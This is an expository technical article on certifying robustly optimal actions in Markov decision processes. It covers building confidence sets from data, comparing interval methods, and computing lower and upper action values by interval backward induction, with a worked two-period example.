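# Certifying robustly optimal actions with lower and upper value bounds

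## The question and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions in sequence to collect as much reward as possible over time. The learner, usually a computer program, rarely has an exact description of its environment. Instead, it has data on past situations, the actions someone took in them, and what followed. It can use the data to estimate how good each action is, but estimates from finite data contain errors, so the action with the highest estimate may not be the best one. An action is robustly optimal if it is the best choice in every environment that is plausible given the data, not only in the one that fits the data most closely.

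The distinction matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a treatment rule learned from hospital records. In his view, nobody should deploy such a rule without a certificate, at a stated level of confidence, that it beats existing practice. Such a certificate requires bounds rather than a comparison of best guesses. It needs a lower bound, which the value of the recommended action cannot fall below, and upper bounds, which the values of its competitors cannot exceed.

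### Decision problems and a two-period example

The usual mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process. Kallenberg, in *Finite State and Action MDPs*, dates the theory from a book by Richard Bellman, although a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on stochastic games already contained one of its main computational methods as a special case. In each period the environment is in some state, such as the position of a vehicle or the condition of a patient. The learner picks an action and receives an immediate numerical reward, and the environment moves to a next state according to fixed transition probabilities. The reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history, and the word "Markov" refers to this property. The rewards and transition probabilities together make up the model.

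The horizon is the number of periods over which rewards count. If it is finite, the learner tries to maximize the expected sum of the rewards. A problem with no fixed end needs discounting to keep the sum finite. A reward that arrives t periods from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor and 0 ≤ γ < 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) scales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, a discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, and an undiscounted total over H periods cannot exceed H.

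A two-period example, which needs no discounting, is enough to show every step of the argument. The learner starts in a state with two actions, A and B. Each leads to one of two second-period states, G (good) or L (low). There the learner chooses between actions x and y, and the problem ends. The numbers below are estimates from data.

| State | Action | Estimated reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
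| Start | A | 0.5 | G with probability 0.8, L with probability 0.2 |
| Start | B | 0.4 | G with probability 0.3, L with probability 0.7 |
| G | x | 0.9 | end |
| G | y | 0.4 | end |
| L | x | 0.3 | end |
| L | y | 0.1 | end |

### Policies, values and backward induction

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state and, over a finite horizon, for each period. Policies may randomise, but Chen and colleagues recall that some policy without randomisation is always optimal from every state at once, so it is enough to consider rules that give a single action per state. The target policy is the one whose optimality is in question. In the example, it gives A at the start and then x in both G and L.

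Two quantities measure how good a policy and its actions are. The state value, V, is the expected total reward from a state onwards under a stated policy. The action value, Q, is the expected total reward from taking a particular action in a state and then following the stated policy. One equation links them:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In the last period, the action value is just the immediate reward because there are no future rewards.

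The second term can outweigh the first. Kallenberg describes the decision maker's problem as balancing immediate and future reward, since an action with a high reward now may lead to a state with low rewards later. If B's immediate reward were 0.7 instead of 0.4, it would exceed A's 0.5, but B would still be the worse choice because A reaches G much more often.

When the model is known, backward induction finds the best policy. It starts at the end. In G, action x pays 0.9 and y pays 0.4, so x is best and G has a state value of 0.9. In L, x pays 0.3 against 0.1, so x is best again and L has a state value of 0.3. With the second period settled, the first-period actions reduce to two numbers:

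Q(start, A) = 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.28

Q(start, B) = 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.88

A is better by 0.40. The higher immediate reward accounts for 0.10 of this. The other 0.30 arises because A raises the probability of reaching G by 0.5, and G is worth 0.6 more than L. The target policy is therefore optimal under the estimates, and three quarters of its advantage at the start depends on what happens in the second period.

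The definition of an action value includes the policy followed afterward, so comparing two first actions makes sense only when the same policy follows both. If the learner chose y in the second period after A, A would be worth only 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.84, less than B followed by x.

Backward induction also avoids searching through whole policies. The example has only eight policies, but a problem with ten states, two actions and ten periods has 2^100. Backward induction solves that larger problem by computing 200 action values.

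### Why the action that looks best may not be best

All of this presupposes a model, and a learner that has only data must first estimate one, most naturally by averaging. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, define the estimated reward of an action in a state as the mean of the rewards recorded for that pair, and the estimated probability of a next state as the share of tries that ended there. If the pair was never tried, the estimate is arbitrary. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe planning with the estimated model as plugging it into the planning equations, which treats it as if it were the truth. Other methods, such as the widely used Q-learning, estimate action values directly, without a model, but they rely on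 the same kind of finite evidence.

Given enough data, planning on an estimated model finds near-optimal policies, and Chen and colleagues report that such methods use samples as efficiently as possible in several standard settings. However, a point estimate does not show how much evidence supports it. The estimated probability that A leads to G is 0.8 whether it did so in four of five tries or in forty of fifty.

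Even-Dar and colleagues bound the chance that a worse action looks better than the best one in the simplest setting, the multi-armed bandit, where there is a single state and the learner tries actions with unknown average rewards. Suppose one action's true average is ε below that of the best, and the learner tries each of the two m times. The worse action can look better only if its observed average is too high by at least ε/2 or the best action's is too low by at least ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent, bounded observations strays from its expected value, each of these events has probability at most exp(−ε²m/2). The chance that the worse action looks better is therefore at most 2 exp(−ε²m/2).

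For ε = 0.1, the difference between the estimated immediate rewards of A and B, a thousand tries of each action reduce this bound to about 1.3 per cent. With a hundred tries the formula gives a number above 1, which is uninformative as a bound on a probability. The bound is cautious, but the danger is real in small samples. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and the true averages are 0.5 and 0.4, then after ten tries of each action the worse one has the strictly higher average about one time in four. The risk grows with the number of actions, since each additional one could look best by chance. By this argument, keeping the total risk below δ with n actions requires (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ) tries of each.

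Planning over several periods relies on more estimates, any of which can be wrong. The figure of 1.28 for A depends on its immediate reward, the probability of reaching G, and the rewards of x in G and L. Suppose that in the true model A and B both have an immediate reward of 0.45, A leads to G with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.6, and the second-period rewards are as estimated. Then A followed by x is worth 1.05 and B followed by x is worth 1.11, so the plan built on the estimates starts with the wrong action.

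Whether the data rule out such a model depends on how much data there is. If A leads to G with probability 0.5, four or more arrivals in five tries will happen about 19 per cent of the time, so a learner with that result has little reason to reject 0.5. Forty or more arrivals in a set of fifty tries would happen in only about one in 84,000 such sets.

### The question and the answer in one inequality

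The analyst can therefore replace the single estimated model with a set of models. Each estimated reward and each estimated set of transition probabilities is given a margin of error, called its confidence radius, which shrinks as the number of tries grows. The plausible set consists of all models that stay within these radii. With suitable radii, it contains the true model with a probability that the analyst chooses in advance, say 95 per cent.

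When can we tell from the data alone that a target action is best in every model of the plausible set? It is sufficient that the target action's lowest value across these models is greater than the highest value of any alternative across them.

When the condition holds, the target action is best in every plausible model, because it is worth at least its lower bound, each alternative is worth at most its upper bound, and the target's lower bound is larger than any of those upper bounds. The margin is the target's lower bound minus the largest upper bound among the alternatives, and the condition holds when the margin is positive. For example, if the data confined the value of the target A to between 1.10 and 1.40 and the value of the alternative B to between 0.70 and 1.00, the margin would be 0.10, and A would be best in every plausible model. If A's range began at 0.95 instead, the margin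 would be −0.05 and the test would fail. B might still not be better in any plausible model, because A's worst case and B's best case may belong to different models.

A policy has to meet the condition in every state, and the reasoning again works backwards from the last period. Suppose x passes the test in both G and L. Then x is the best second-period choice in every plausible model, so the value of A followed by x is the highest value A can have, and the same is true of B. If, assuming x follows either action, A also has a positive margin over B at the start, the whole policy is optimal in every plausible model. Without the second-period result, the margin would prove only that A is better than B for a learner that then chooses x.

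### Where the idea comes from

Comparing lower and upper bounds began as a way to save computation. MacQueen's *A Modified Dynamic Programming Method for Markovian Decision Problems* (1965) gave a planning algorithm for known models that produces an upper and a lower bound on the optimal return at every iteration. A 1967 letter, *A Test for Suboptimal Actions in Markovian Decision Problems*, used the bounds from the version published in 1966 to discard actions permanently before planning had finished, which cut the computation on a car-replacement problem by a conservative 75 per cent. The only uncertainty in this work came from the unfinished calculation. In *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, Dean, Givan and Leach (1997) made the model itself uncertain by replacing each reward and transition probability with an interval.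 A pessimistic model from the resulting family gives lower bounds on the optimal values, and an optimistic one gives upper bounds. They wanted to merge similar states of very large problems, and later studied such families in their own right in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000). Even-Dar and colleagues derived the bounds from data, so that a learner could stop trying an action once its upper estimate fell below another action's lower estimate. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, then used both bounds to predict the choices of learners whose algorithms are unknown. In their setting, an attacker edits the rewards in a dataset to steer several learners towards a target policy. The attacker assumes only that the learners' policies solve some game that is plausible given the data, and that no learner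 takes an action that is worse for it than some alternative whatever the others do. The edits must therefore raise the lower bound of each target action above the upper bounds of all its alternatives.

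## Building the set of plausible models from data

An analyst builds the plausible set by counting outcomes in the data, computing averages, and placing an interval around each average, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to contain the true values at once. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes this as a standard technique for transition probabilities. Rewards can be handled the same way.

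### From counts to a plausible set

The counts and averages produce the estimated model, and each estimate in it needs a confidence radius. Hoeffding's inequality, which also limits the chance that a worse action looks better than the best one, supplies the simplest. If n independent observations all lie between 0 and 1, the interval

observed average ± √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

contains the true average with probability at least 1 − α. Here α is the error probability that the analyst allows for this one interval.

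The plausible set contains the true model only if every interval contains its true value. If eight independent intervals each miss their true value 5 per cent of the time, at least one will miss in about a third of datasets. Analysts usually correct for this using the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). With m intervals, setting α = δ/m for each keeps the chance that any of them misses to at most δ. The intervals need not be independent, so the analyst can use the same records to compute several of them.

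The two-period example needs eight intervals, six for the rewards and two for the probabilities that A and B lead to G. The probabilities of L need no separate intervals, because each is one minus the probability of G and has the same error. With a total allowance of 5 per cent, α is 0.00625 and ln(2/α) is about 5.77. Solving the formula for n gives 289 visits to each state and action pair for a radius of 0.10, and halving the radius to 0.05 takes about four times as many, 1,154.

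A radius of 0.05 requires 1,154 visits to each pair, and some pairs are harder to reach than others. If every run starts at the beginning of the problem, it includes only one second-period action, so visiting each of the four second-period pairs 1,154 times takes at least 4,616 runs. The number of intervals matters much less, because the required visits grow only with its logarithm. With 8,000 intervals instead of eight, the same radius would require 2,536 visits per pair.

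The resulting plausible set contains the true model with probability at least 95 per cent. In every model in the set, the transition probabilities of each pair must still sum to one. The set allows any plausible behaviour of A to occur with any plausible behaviour of B, which makes it simpler to compute action values from the radii later but wastes information if the analyst knows that A and B are linked. If the analyst knows that two transitions have the same probability, they can pool the counts, so that two pairs with 577 visits each get the radius of one pair with 1,154 visits.

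Looser links between unknown probabilities also narrow the set of plausible models. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that sends messages over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a message gets through is a known weighted sum of the two channels' unknown reliabilities. The intervals for different positions therefore restrict the same two unknowns, and together they exclude models that would be allowed if each interval were treated separately. Finding the policy with the best worst case over such a linked set is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set until the probabilities for each state-action pair can again vary separately.

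### Narrower intervals from the same records

Hoeffding's radius depends only on n and α, so an analyst can plan the number of visits before collecting data. The formula works for both rewards and probabilities. The radius is large because it has to hold for the most variable observations possible between 0 and 1.

The empirical Bernstein interval replaces this worst case with the variance in the data, σ̂²:

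observed average ± [ √( 2σ̂² ln(3/α) / n ) + 7 ln(3/α) / (3(n − 1)) ]

Part of the last term allows for error in the variance estimate. The term shrinks faster than the square-root term as n grows, but it is large in small samples.

For a transition probability there is a more exact method. A visit either leads to s′ or does not, so the number of arrivals follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson interval uses that distribution directly. Suppose s′ followed k times in n visits. The lower end of the interval is the probability at which k or more arrivals would happen with chance α/2. The upper end is the probability at which k or fewer would happen with chance α/2. Most statistical software computes them as quantiles of the beta distribution:

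lower end = the α/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper end = the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

If k is 0, the lower end is 0, and if k equals n, the upper end is 1. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that this interval never extends beyond Hoeffding's. The interval from k and n does not apply to rewards that can take values between 0 and 1.

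The table compares the radii at α = 0.00625 for the estimated probability of 0.8 that A leads to G and for a steady reward with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Interval | Probability 0.8, 289 visits | Probability 0.8, 1,154 visits | Steady reward, 289 visits | Steady reward, 1,154 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.133 | 0.054 | 0.071 | 0.023 |
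| Clopper–Pearson | 0.066 | 0.033 | does not apply | does not apply |

For the transition probability, the Bernstein interval is worse than Hoeffding's at both sample sizes. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) similarly found in *What Are the Odds?* that methods of this kind beat Hoeffding's only in large samples and for probabilities away from one half. For a probability near 0.8, Clopper–Pearson would reach a radius of 0.05 after about 500 visits. For the steady reward, Bernstein cuts the radius by more than half at 1,154 visits. It is therefore sensible to use Clopper–Pearson for transitions and Bernstein for rewards that vary little, provided the analyst chooses before seeing which interval is narrower.

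Some textbook intervals are narrower still, but they lack the coverage guarantee that the plausible set needs. Meggendorfer and colleagues reject several of them, including the Wald interval, which extends a multiple of the estimated standard error on either side of the estimate. These intervals miss the true probability too often in small samples, or reach the stated confidence only on average over all possible values of that probability.

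Another approach places one region around the whole next-state distribution. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. By an inequality due to Weissman and co-authors, the true distribution over k possible next states lies, with probability at least 1 − α, within an L1 distance of

√( 2 (ln(2^k − 2) + ln(1/α)) / n )

from the estimated one. When k is 2, the L1 distance is twice the error in either probability, and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's interval. With more next states, the radius grows roughly as the square root of k.

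Meggendorfer and colleagues prefer separate intervals for this reason, and recommend restructuring a model so that each pair has few next states. Without restructuring, which method is tighter depends on the values of the next states. For example, a pair might have ten next states with estimated probabilities of 0.1 each, 1,154 visits and α = 0.00625 for the pair as a whole. The L1 radius is 0.144, so a plausible model can shift at most 0.072 of probability from some next states to others. Ten Hoeffding intervals that split the same α have a radius of 0.059 each, but together they let 0.296 move from five of the states to the other five. The L1 region is tighter if the ten states differ widely in value, whereas separate intervals are tighter if only one state's value differs from the rest.

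Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how much data better intervals save in statistical model checking, which tests properties of probabilistic systems by sampling them. Their baseline followed the common practice of splitting the error allowance equally over all transitions and using Hoeffding's interval for each. On a set of standard test models, the baseline required 1.20 to 1.44 times as many samples as Clopper–Pearson, and 1.28 times on average, to learn every transition probability to a given precision. Using a single interval where there are only two next states reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.05, and replacing the union bound with a formula for independent events reduced it by a factor of 1.01.

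Ignoring parts of a model that could not affect the answer saved far more samples. In nine tests with a concrete goal, such as finding the probability that a network protocol misses a deadline, the improved method matched the baseline's precision with between about half and less than 1 per cent of the baseline's samples. In the most extreme case, it needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. A certificate of optimality would probably benefit less, since it depends on the values of all actions in all states rather than on the probability of one event.

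### Next states and actions missing from the data

The intervals describe how often known next states occur. A further problem arises if the analyst does not know the support of the distribution, which is the set of possible next states. In the example, the analyst assumed that A and B lead only to G or L.

Suppose instead that a third state, H, might follow A but never did in 1,154 visits. A count of zero does not prove that the probability is zero. Clopper–Pearson gives H an interval from 0 to about 0.005, whereas Hoeffding's interval at the same α would extend to 0.05. A probability of 0.005 can change the value of A only slightly over a short horizon with bounded rewards, but can change it greatly when there is no time limit. Kueffner and colleagues use the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance on each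 toss and 0 otherwise, and we cannot distinguish the two cases from any finite run of tails.

The analyst can rule out unseen next states in two ways. The support may be known from the design of the system, as with a machine whose possible faults are all documented. Otherwise, it is enough to know a minimum probability that every real transition must have. The analyst then uses part of the error allowance, say half, to find the support, and computes a lower bound on the probability of each next state seen so far. If these bounds sum to more than one minus the minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another state. For example, lower bounds of 0.75 for G and 0.15 for L leave at most 0.10 for anything else, which excludes a third next state if every real transition has a probability of at least 0.15. The list of available actions must also be complete, because an overlooked action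 could be better than all the others.

If the data contain no trials of an action, Schnitzer and colleagues give its reward and each of its transition probabilities the interval from 0 to 1. The guarantee still holds, because these intervals always contain the true values, but the plausible set becomes very wide for that action. If the records contained no use of y in L, the plausible set would include models in which y has a reward of 1 there. Action x, with an estimated reward of 0.3, could not then be robustly optimal in L, however many visits the analyst had for every other state-action pair. The analyst would need a few trials of y in L.

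### Collecting data until the result looks good

All of the intervals above assume that the outcomes did not influence the number of observations. This holds if the size of the dataset was fixed in advance, but not if an analyst collects some data, runs the test, and collects more when the target action does not pass.

If an interval has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong at 100 visits and again at 200 visits, the chance that it is wrong at least once can exceed 5 per cent. An analyst who stops at the first favourable result selects for lucky samples. Waiting until the margin turns positive creates this problem because the margin depends on the outcomes, but waiting until a single Hoeffding radius falls to 0.05 is harmless because that radius depends only on the number of visits.

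Kueffner and colleagues report that most published methods for sampling and checking Markov decision processes make this mistake. They list six works that reuse the full error allowance at each look and whose proofs of correctness therefore fail. Their general argument rests on the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running averages stray. In n tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads keeps returning to a distance of almost

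√( ln ln n / (2n) )

from one half, however long the tossing continues. Hoeffding's radius is √( ln(2/α) / (2n) ). The two expressions differ only in the numerator, where ln(2/α) is fixed and ln ln n grows without limit. At some point the average must therefore leave the interval. An analyst who looks after every toss and never stops looking will, with probability one, see an interval that excludes the truth. Kueffner and colleagues prove the same for any interval that contains the observed average and shrinks at the usual rate, including the empirical Bernstein and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

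The theorem overstates the practical danger for Hoeffding's interval. With α at 5 per cent, ln ln n overtakes ln(2/α) only when n exceeds e^40, or more than 10^17 tosses. An interval can fail much earlier by chance, but Hoeffding's is also wider than it needs to be. For a fair coin and a large fixed n, an interval with a nominal 5 per cent error rate misses the truth less than 1 per cent of the time. Kueffner and colleagues concede that they found no case in which existing Hoeffding-based programs fail reliably. Clopper–Pearson intervals are less conservative, and earlier statistical work had shown that stopping at a target width breaks their guarantee for some settings. An analyst who switches to narrower intervals therefore has more reason to correct for repeated looks at the data.

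One correction is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the allowance among them. In the two-period example, five planned looks turn eight intervals into forty, and a radius of 0.05 at the last look then takes 1,476 visits per pair instead of 1,154. If the number of looks has no limit, the shares must form a series with a finite sum, such as 6/(π²i²) for look i. Halving the share at each look also gives a finite sum, but the shares shrink so fast that, with a look after every 100 visits, Hoeffding's radius would never fall below 0.059.

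A confidence sequence needs no schedule. It is a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain the true value together with probability at least 1 − α, so the analyst may stop at any time and for any reason. To construct one, the analyst can test every candidate value q of a transition probability as the data arrive. Each candidate starts with a score of 1. Before each visit, the analyst estimates the probability of each outcome from the earlier visits. After the visit, the analyst multiplies the score by the estimated probability of the observed outcome, divided by its probability under q. If q is the true value, the expected score remains 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The analyst discards each candidate whose score has reached 1/α and keeps the rest as the interval. In the best constructions, the squared radius is proportional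 to (ln ln n + ln(1/α))/n, where the slowly growing term ln ln n accounts for the unlimited looks.

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard verification models, with ten runs for each of 320 combinations of model and method. Each method had to estimate the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal to a set precision, with known support. For each model, they divided the number of samples each method used by the number the best method used, then averaged these ratios across models. The top method, which applies the scoring idea to the whole next-state distribution at once, averaged 1.3. The only earlier method they considered sound, from 2019, averaged 50 after they corrected it, which is the source of their headline figure of 50 times fewer samples on average.

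Confidence sequences do not account for all of that gap. The 2019 method uses Hoeffding's interval, a rapidly shrinking allowance and very large batches of data. The best method that kept the older cycle of sampling, building intervals and solving scored 5.9, using Clopper–Pearson intervals and a better division of the allowance. The new methods also update their value estimates during sampling and direct further samples to promising actions, which is not possible with a fixed dataset. Someone who already has a fixed dataset and will test it once gains nothing from a confidence sequence.

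### Errors that no interval width covers

A confidence radius measures the error from having too few observations. It is valid only if the observations come from the process the analyst wants to study, and collecting more data doesn't fix the problem if they don't. Deliberate tampering violates this assumption, but unaltered data can violate it too.

Hidden confounding is the hardest of these failures to detect. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines an unmeasured confounder as a factor that influences both the action and the reward but is absent from the data. The same problem arises when the factor influences the next state. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seeing from doing. The share of cases in which G followed A may differ from the probability that G follows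 if someone chooses A.

Suppose that A and B are treatments and that half of the patients have a mild form of an illness, which the doctors notice but do not record. The doctors give A to 90 per cent of the mild cases and B to 90 per cent of the severe ones. Among mild cases, A leads to G with probability 0.87 and B with probability 0.93. Among severe cases, the probabilities are 0.17 and 0.23. B is therefore more likely to lead to G in both groups. Yet the records show G after A in 80 per cent of cases and after B in 30 per cent, as in the two-period example, because A went mostly to patients who were likely to do well on either treatment. For a patient of unknown severity, the true probabilities are 0.52 for A and 0.58 for B, both far outside the intervals of radius 0.05. If severity affects nothing else, A's advantage in total reward falls from 0.40 to about 0.06. A larger dataset would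 narrow the intervals without correcting this error.

An analyst cannot detect the problem from the records alone because, as *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, environments that respond differently to a chosen action can produce the same data. The paper takes the worst case over every environment that fits the records, which gives a valid lower bound without access to the hidden factor. In the sensitivity analysis Steier describes, the analyst assumes a limit on the confounder's influence and reports the resulting range of policy values. A wide range is a reason to collect better data before trusting the result. The most direct check is a small experiment. If the doctors assigned A at random to 289 patients and about 52 per cent of them reached G, the experimental interval of 0.42 to 0.62 would not overlap the recorded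 one of 0.75 to 0.85.

In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) show in a related problem that a gap between lower and upper bounds can remain when sampling error is almost gone. They ask what would have happened on a particular past occasion if the actions had been different. Many causal models share the same transition probabilities but imply different answers to this question. In a small navigation task, the paper bounds the reward that a better policy would have earned on each of 100 observed occasions. With 10,000 simulated paths, the lower and upper bounds averaged 183 and 398. With a million paths, they averaged 241 and 389, close to the 249 and 387 that follow from the exact transition probabilities. No amount of data of this kind would close the remaining gap. The method does not fix the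 medical example, because it assumes that the recorded state alone determines the action, and the paper leaves hidden confounding to future work. But the results show why an analyst should keep causal uncertainty separate from the confidence radius.

Drift is easier to find, because an analyst can split the data by time and compute separate intervals. Kueffner and colleagues assume fixed transition probabilities and leave changing ones to later work. If A led to G with probability 0.9 in the first half of the records and 0.7 in the second, the average would be 0.8, and an interval from 0.75 to 0.85 would contain neither the old probability nor the current one. With 577 visits in each half, the Hoeffding radius is 0.07, so the separate intervals run from 0.83 to 0.97 and from 0.63 to 0.77, and no single probability lies in both. Overlapping intervals would not rule out drift, since the probability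 could have changed by a small amount and still be within both.

The records may also give one label to different states. If x in G yields 0.8 when the patient arrived through A and 1.0 when the patient arrived through B, with equal numbers of each, the average is 0.9, which overstates the value of A and understates that of B. Kueffner and colleagues note that all the methods they survey require the exact state to be visible at every moment. Splitting the visits to G by what came before provides a check. Under the Markov property the two groups should behave alike, so non-overlapping intervals are evidence that the label covers more than one state.

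All the formulas above count each visit as an independent draw, so dependent samples make the intervals too narrow, though they do not necessarily shift the centres. If the records contain every result four times, perhaps because the same patient appears on four successive days, 1,154 entries include only about 289 independent ones, and the correct radius is 0.10 rather than 0.05.

A test on held-out data can expose intervals that are too narrow. The analyst sets part of the data aside, computes intervals for the same quantities from each part, and counts how many pairs fail to overlap. Two valid intervals, each with error probability α, fail to overlap with probability at most 2α, so a clearly higher rate means the intervals are too narrow. The split has to keep all of a patient's records together, because a random split of entries would put copies of the same result on both sides and make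 the intervals agree. The test does not expose confounding, because the same doctors made the decisions in both parts.

To check the procedure by simulation, the analyst writes down a model, generates many datasets from it, builds a plausible set from each one and counts how often the set fails to contain the model. With a total error allowance of 5 per cent, this should happen in at most about 50 of 1,000 datasets, apart from chance variation. More failures suggest a wrong formula, an incorrectly divided allowance or repeated looks at the data without correction. Kueffner and colleagues ran statistical tests of this kind on each of their methods and compared the results with a second, independent program. These checks are needed because code can be wrong even when the written procedure is sound. The original code of the 2019 method, for example, did not divide the error allowance properly.

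## Computing the lower and upper action values

Two runs of backward induction compute an action's lower and upper values. The lower value comes from using the worst plausible reward and the worst plausible transition at every step, and the upper value comes from using the best. An analyst cannot evaluate the action separately in every plausible model because there are usually infinitely many.

### The two recursions

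Let r⁻(s, a) and r⁺(s, a) be the lowest and highest plausible rewards of action a in state s, and let π(s) be the target policy's action there. In the last period, the lower action value Q⁻ is r⁻ and the upper action value Q⁺ is r⁺. In every earlier period,

Q⁻(s, a) = r⁻(s, a) + min Σ P(s′) · V⁻(s′)

Q⁺(s, a) = r⁺(s, a) + max Σ P(s′) · V⁺(s′)

The minimum and maximum are over all plausible next-state distributions P for that state and action. The state values on the right are for the next period and equal the action values at the target policy's action: V⁻(s) = Q⁻(s, π(s)) and V⁺(s) = Q⁺(s, π(s)).

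The proof that these numbers enclose the action value in every plausible model works backwards from the end. In the last period the action value is just the reward, which lies between r⁻ and r⁺ by the definition of the plausible set. For an earlier period, take any plausible model, with reward r, transition probabilities P and state values V, and suppose that V⁻ ≤ V ≤ V⁺ already holds in the following period. Then

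Q(s, a) = r + Σ P · V ≥ r⁻ + Σ P · V⁻ ≥ r⁻ + min Σ P′ · V⁻ = Q⁻(s, a)

The first inequality holds because probabilities are never negative, so lower next-state values cannot raise the sum. The second holds because P is one of the plausible distributions P′ over which the minimum is taken. Reversing the signs gives the upper bound. The enclosure holds for all actions, including π(s), so it also holds for the state values, and we can repeat the argument one period earlier. Jafarpour and Coogan prove the single-step inequality for models with intervals around both rewards and transition probabilities in *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

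### Finding the worst transition by sorting

The minimum over P looks like the hard part, since the plausible distributions also form an infinite set. With an interval for each probability, however, a short procedure finds it exactly:

1. Sort the next states by V⁻, lowest first.
2. Give every next state its lowest plausible probability.
3. Subtract the total from one to find how much probability remains.
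4. Go down the list, raising each probability to its highest plausible value until nothing remains.

For the upper action value, the list is sorted by V⁺, highest first. The result is optimal by an exchange argument. If a distribution left a worse state below its maximum probability and a better state above its minimum, moving a little probability from the better state to the worse one would lower the expected value. After step 4, no such move is possible.

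Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, with estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a radius of 0.05 around each. The lowest plausible probabilities are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15, which leaves 0.15 to distribute. Of this, 0.10 goes to the worst state, which brings it to its limit of 0.25, and the other 0.05 goes to the middle state. The expected next value is then 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.66, compared with 0.69 under the estimates.

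For an L1 region the procedure is shorter. The analyst starts from the estimated probabilities and moves probability equal to half the L1 radius to the worst state, taking it from the best state first, then from the next best if the best runs out. With an L1 radius of 0.10 in the same example, 0.05 moves from the state worth 0.9 to the state worth 0.3, which again gives 0.66.

*IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) gives the interval version in about a dozen lines of code. It also runs this version in parallel on a graphics processor, since the sorting and the running total of distributed probability both split into independent pieces. Jafarpour and Coogan write the same step as a closed formula, which is correct, but their proof swaps the upper and lower probabilities, so it is safer to program from the formula.

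Sorting also avoids listing the extreme points of the plausible set, which can grow exponentially in number with the number of next states. In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared a program that lists these points with their own, which optimises over the set directly. On a model with 100 states and a long-run average reward, the first program ran out of memory and theirs finished in under a second.

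### The intervals for A and B

In the two-period example, a radius of 0.05 applies to every reward and to the probability of reaching G. The second-period action values depend only on the reward intervals. Action x is worth between 0.85 and 0.95 in G and between 0.25 and 0.35 in L. Action y is worth between 0.35 and 0.45 in G and between 0.05 and 0.15 in L.

At the start, L is the worse next state in both recursions. The lower values therefore use the smallest plausible probability of G, and the upper values use the largest:

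Q⁻(start, A) = 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.15

Q⁺(start, A) = 0.55 + 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 1.41

Q⁻(start, B) = 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75

Q⁺(start, B) = 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 1.01

With 1,154 visits to each pair, both true action values lie in these intervals with probability at least 95 per cent.

The lower value of A is 0.13 below its estimate of 1.28. The uncertain reward of A and the uncertain second-period rewards each account for 0.05 of this. The uncertain transition accounts for the remaining 0.03, because shifting 0.05 of probability from G to L loses 0.05 times the difference of 0.6 between their values. If G and L had the same value, uncertainty about the transition probabilities would not affect the lower value of A.

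### When the bounds are exact

The enclosure proof works for any plausible set, but the bounds may be wider than necessary. They are exact if some plausible model attains them. In the example, a model attains them if every reward is 0.05 below its estimate and the probabilities of G are 0.75 after A and 0.25 after B, which makes A worth 1.15 and B worth 0.75.

This model is in the plausible set because the set restricts each reward and each transition distribution separately. Researchers call such a set rectangular because in a rectangle the range of one coordinate does not depend on the other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) distinguishes two versions. In an sa-rectangular set, the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs, while in an s-rectangular set it is independent across states but may be linked across the actions within a state. The separate confidence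 radii used here give an sa-rectangular set, so the worst choices for all pairs can occur together in one model.

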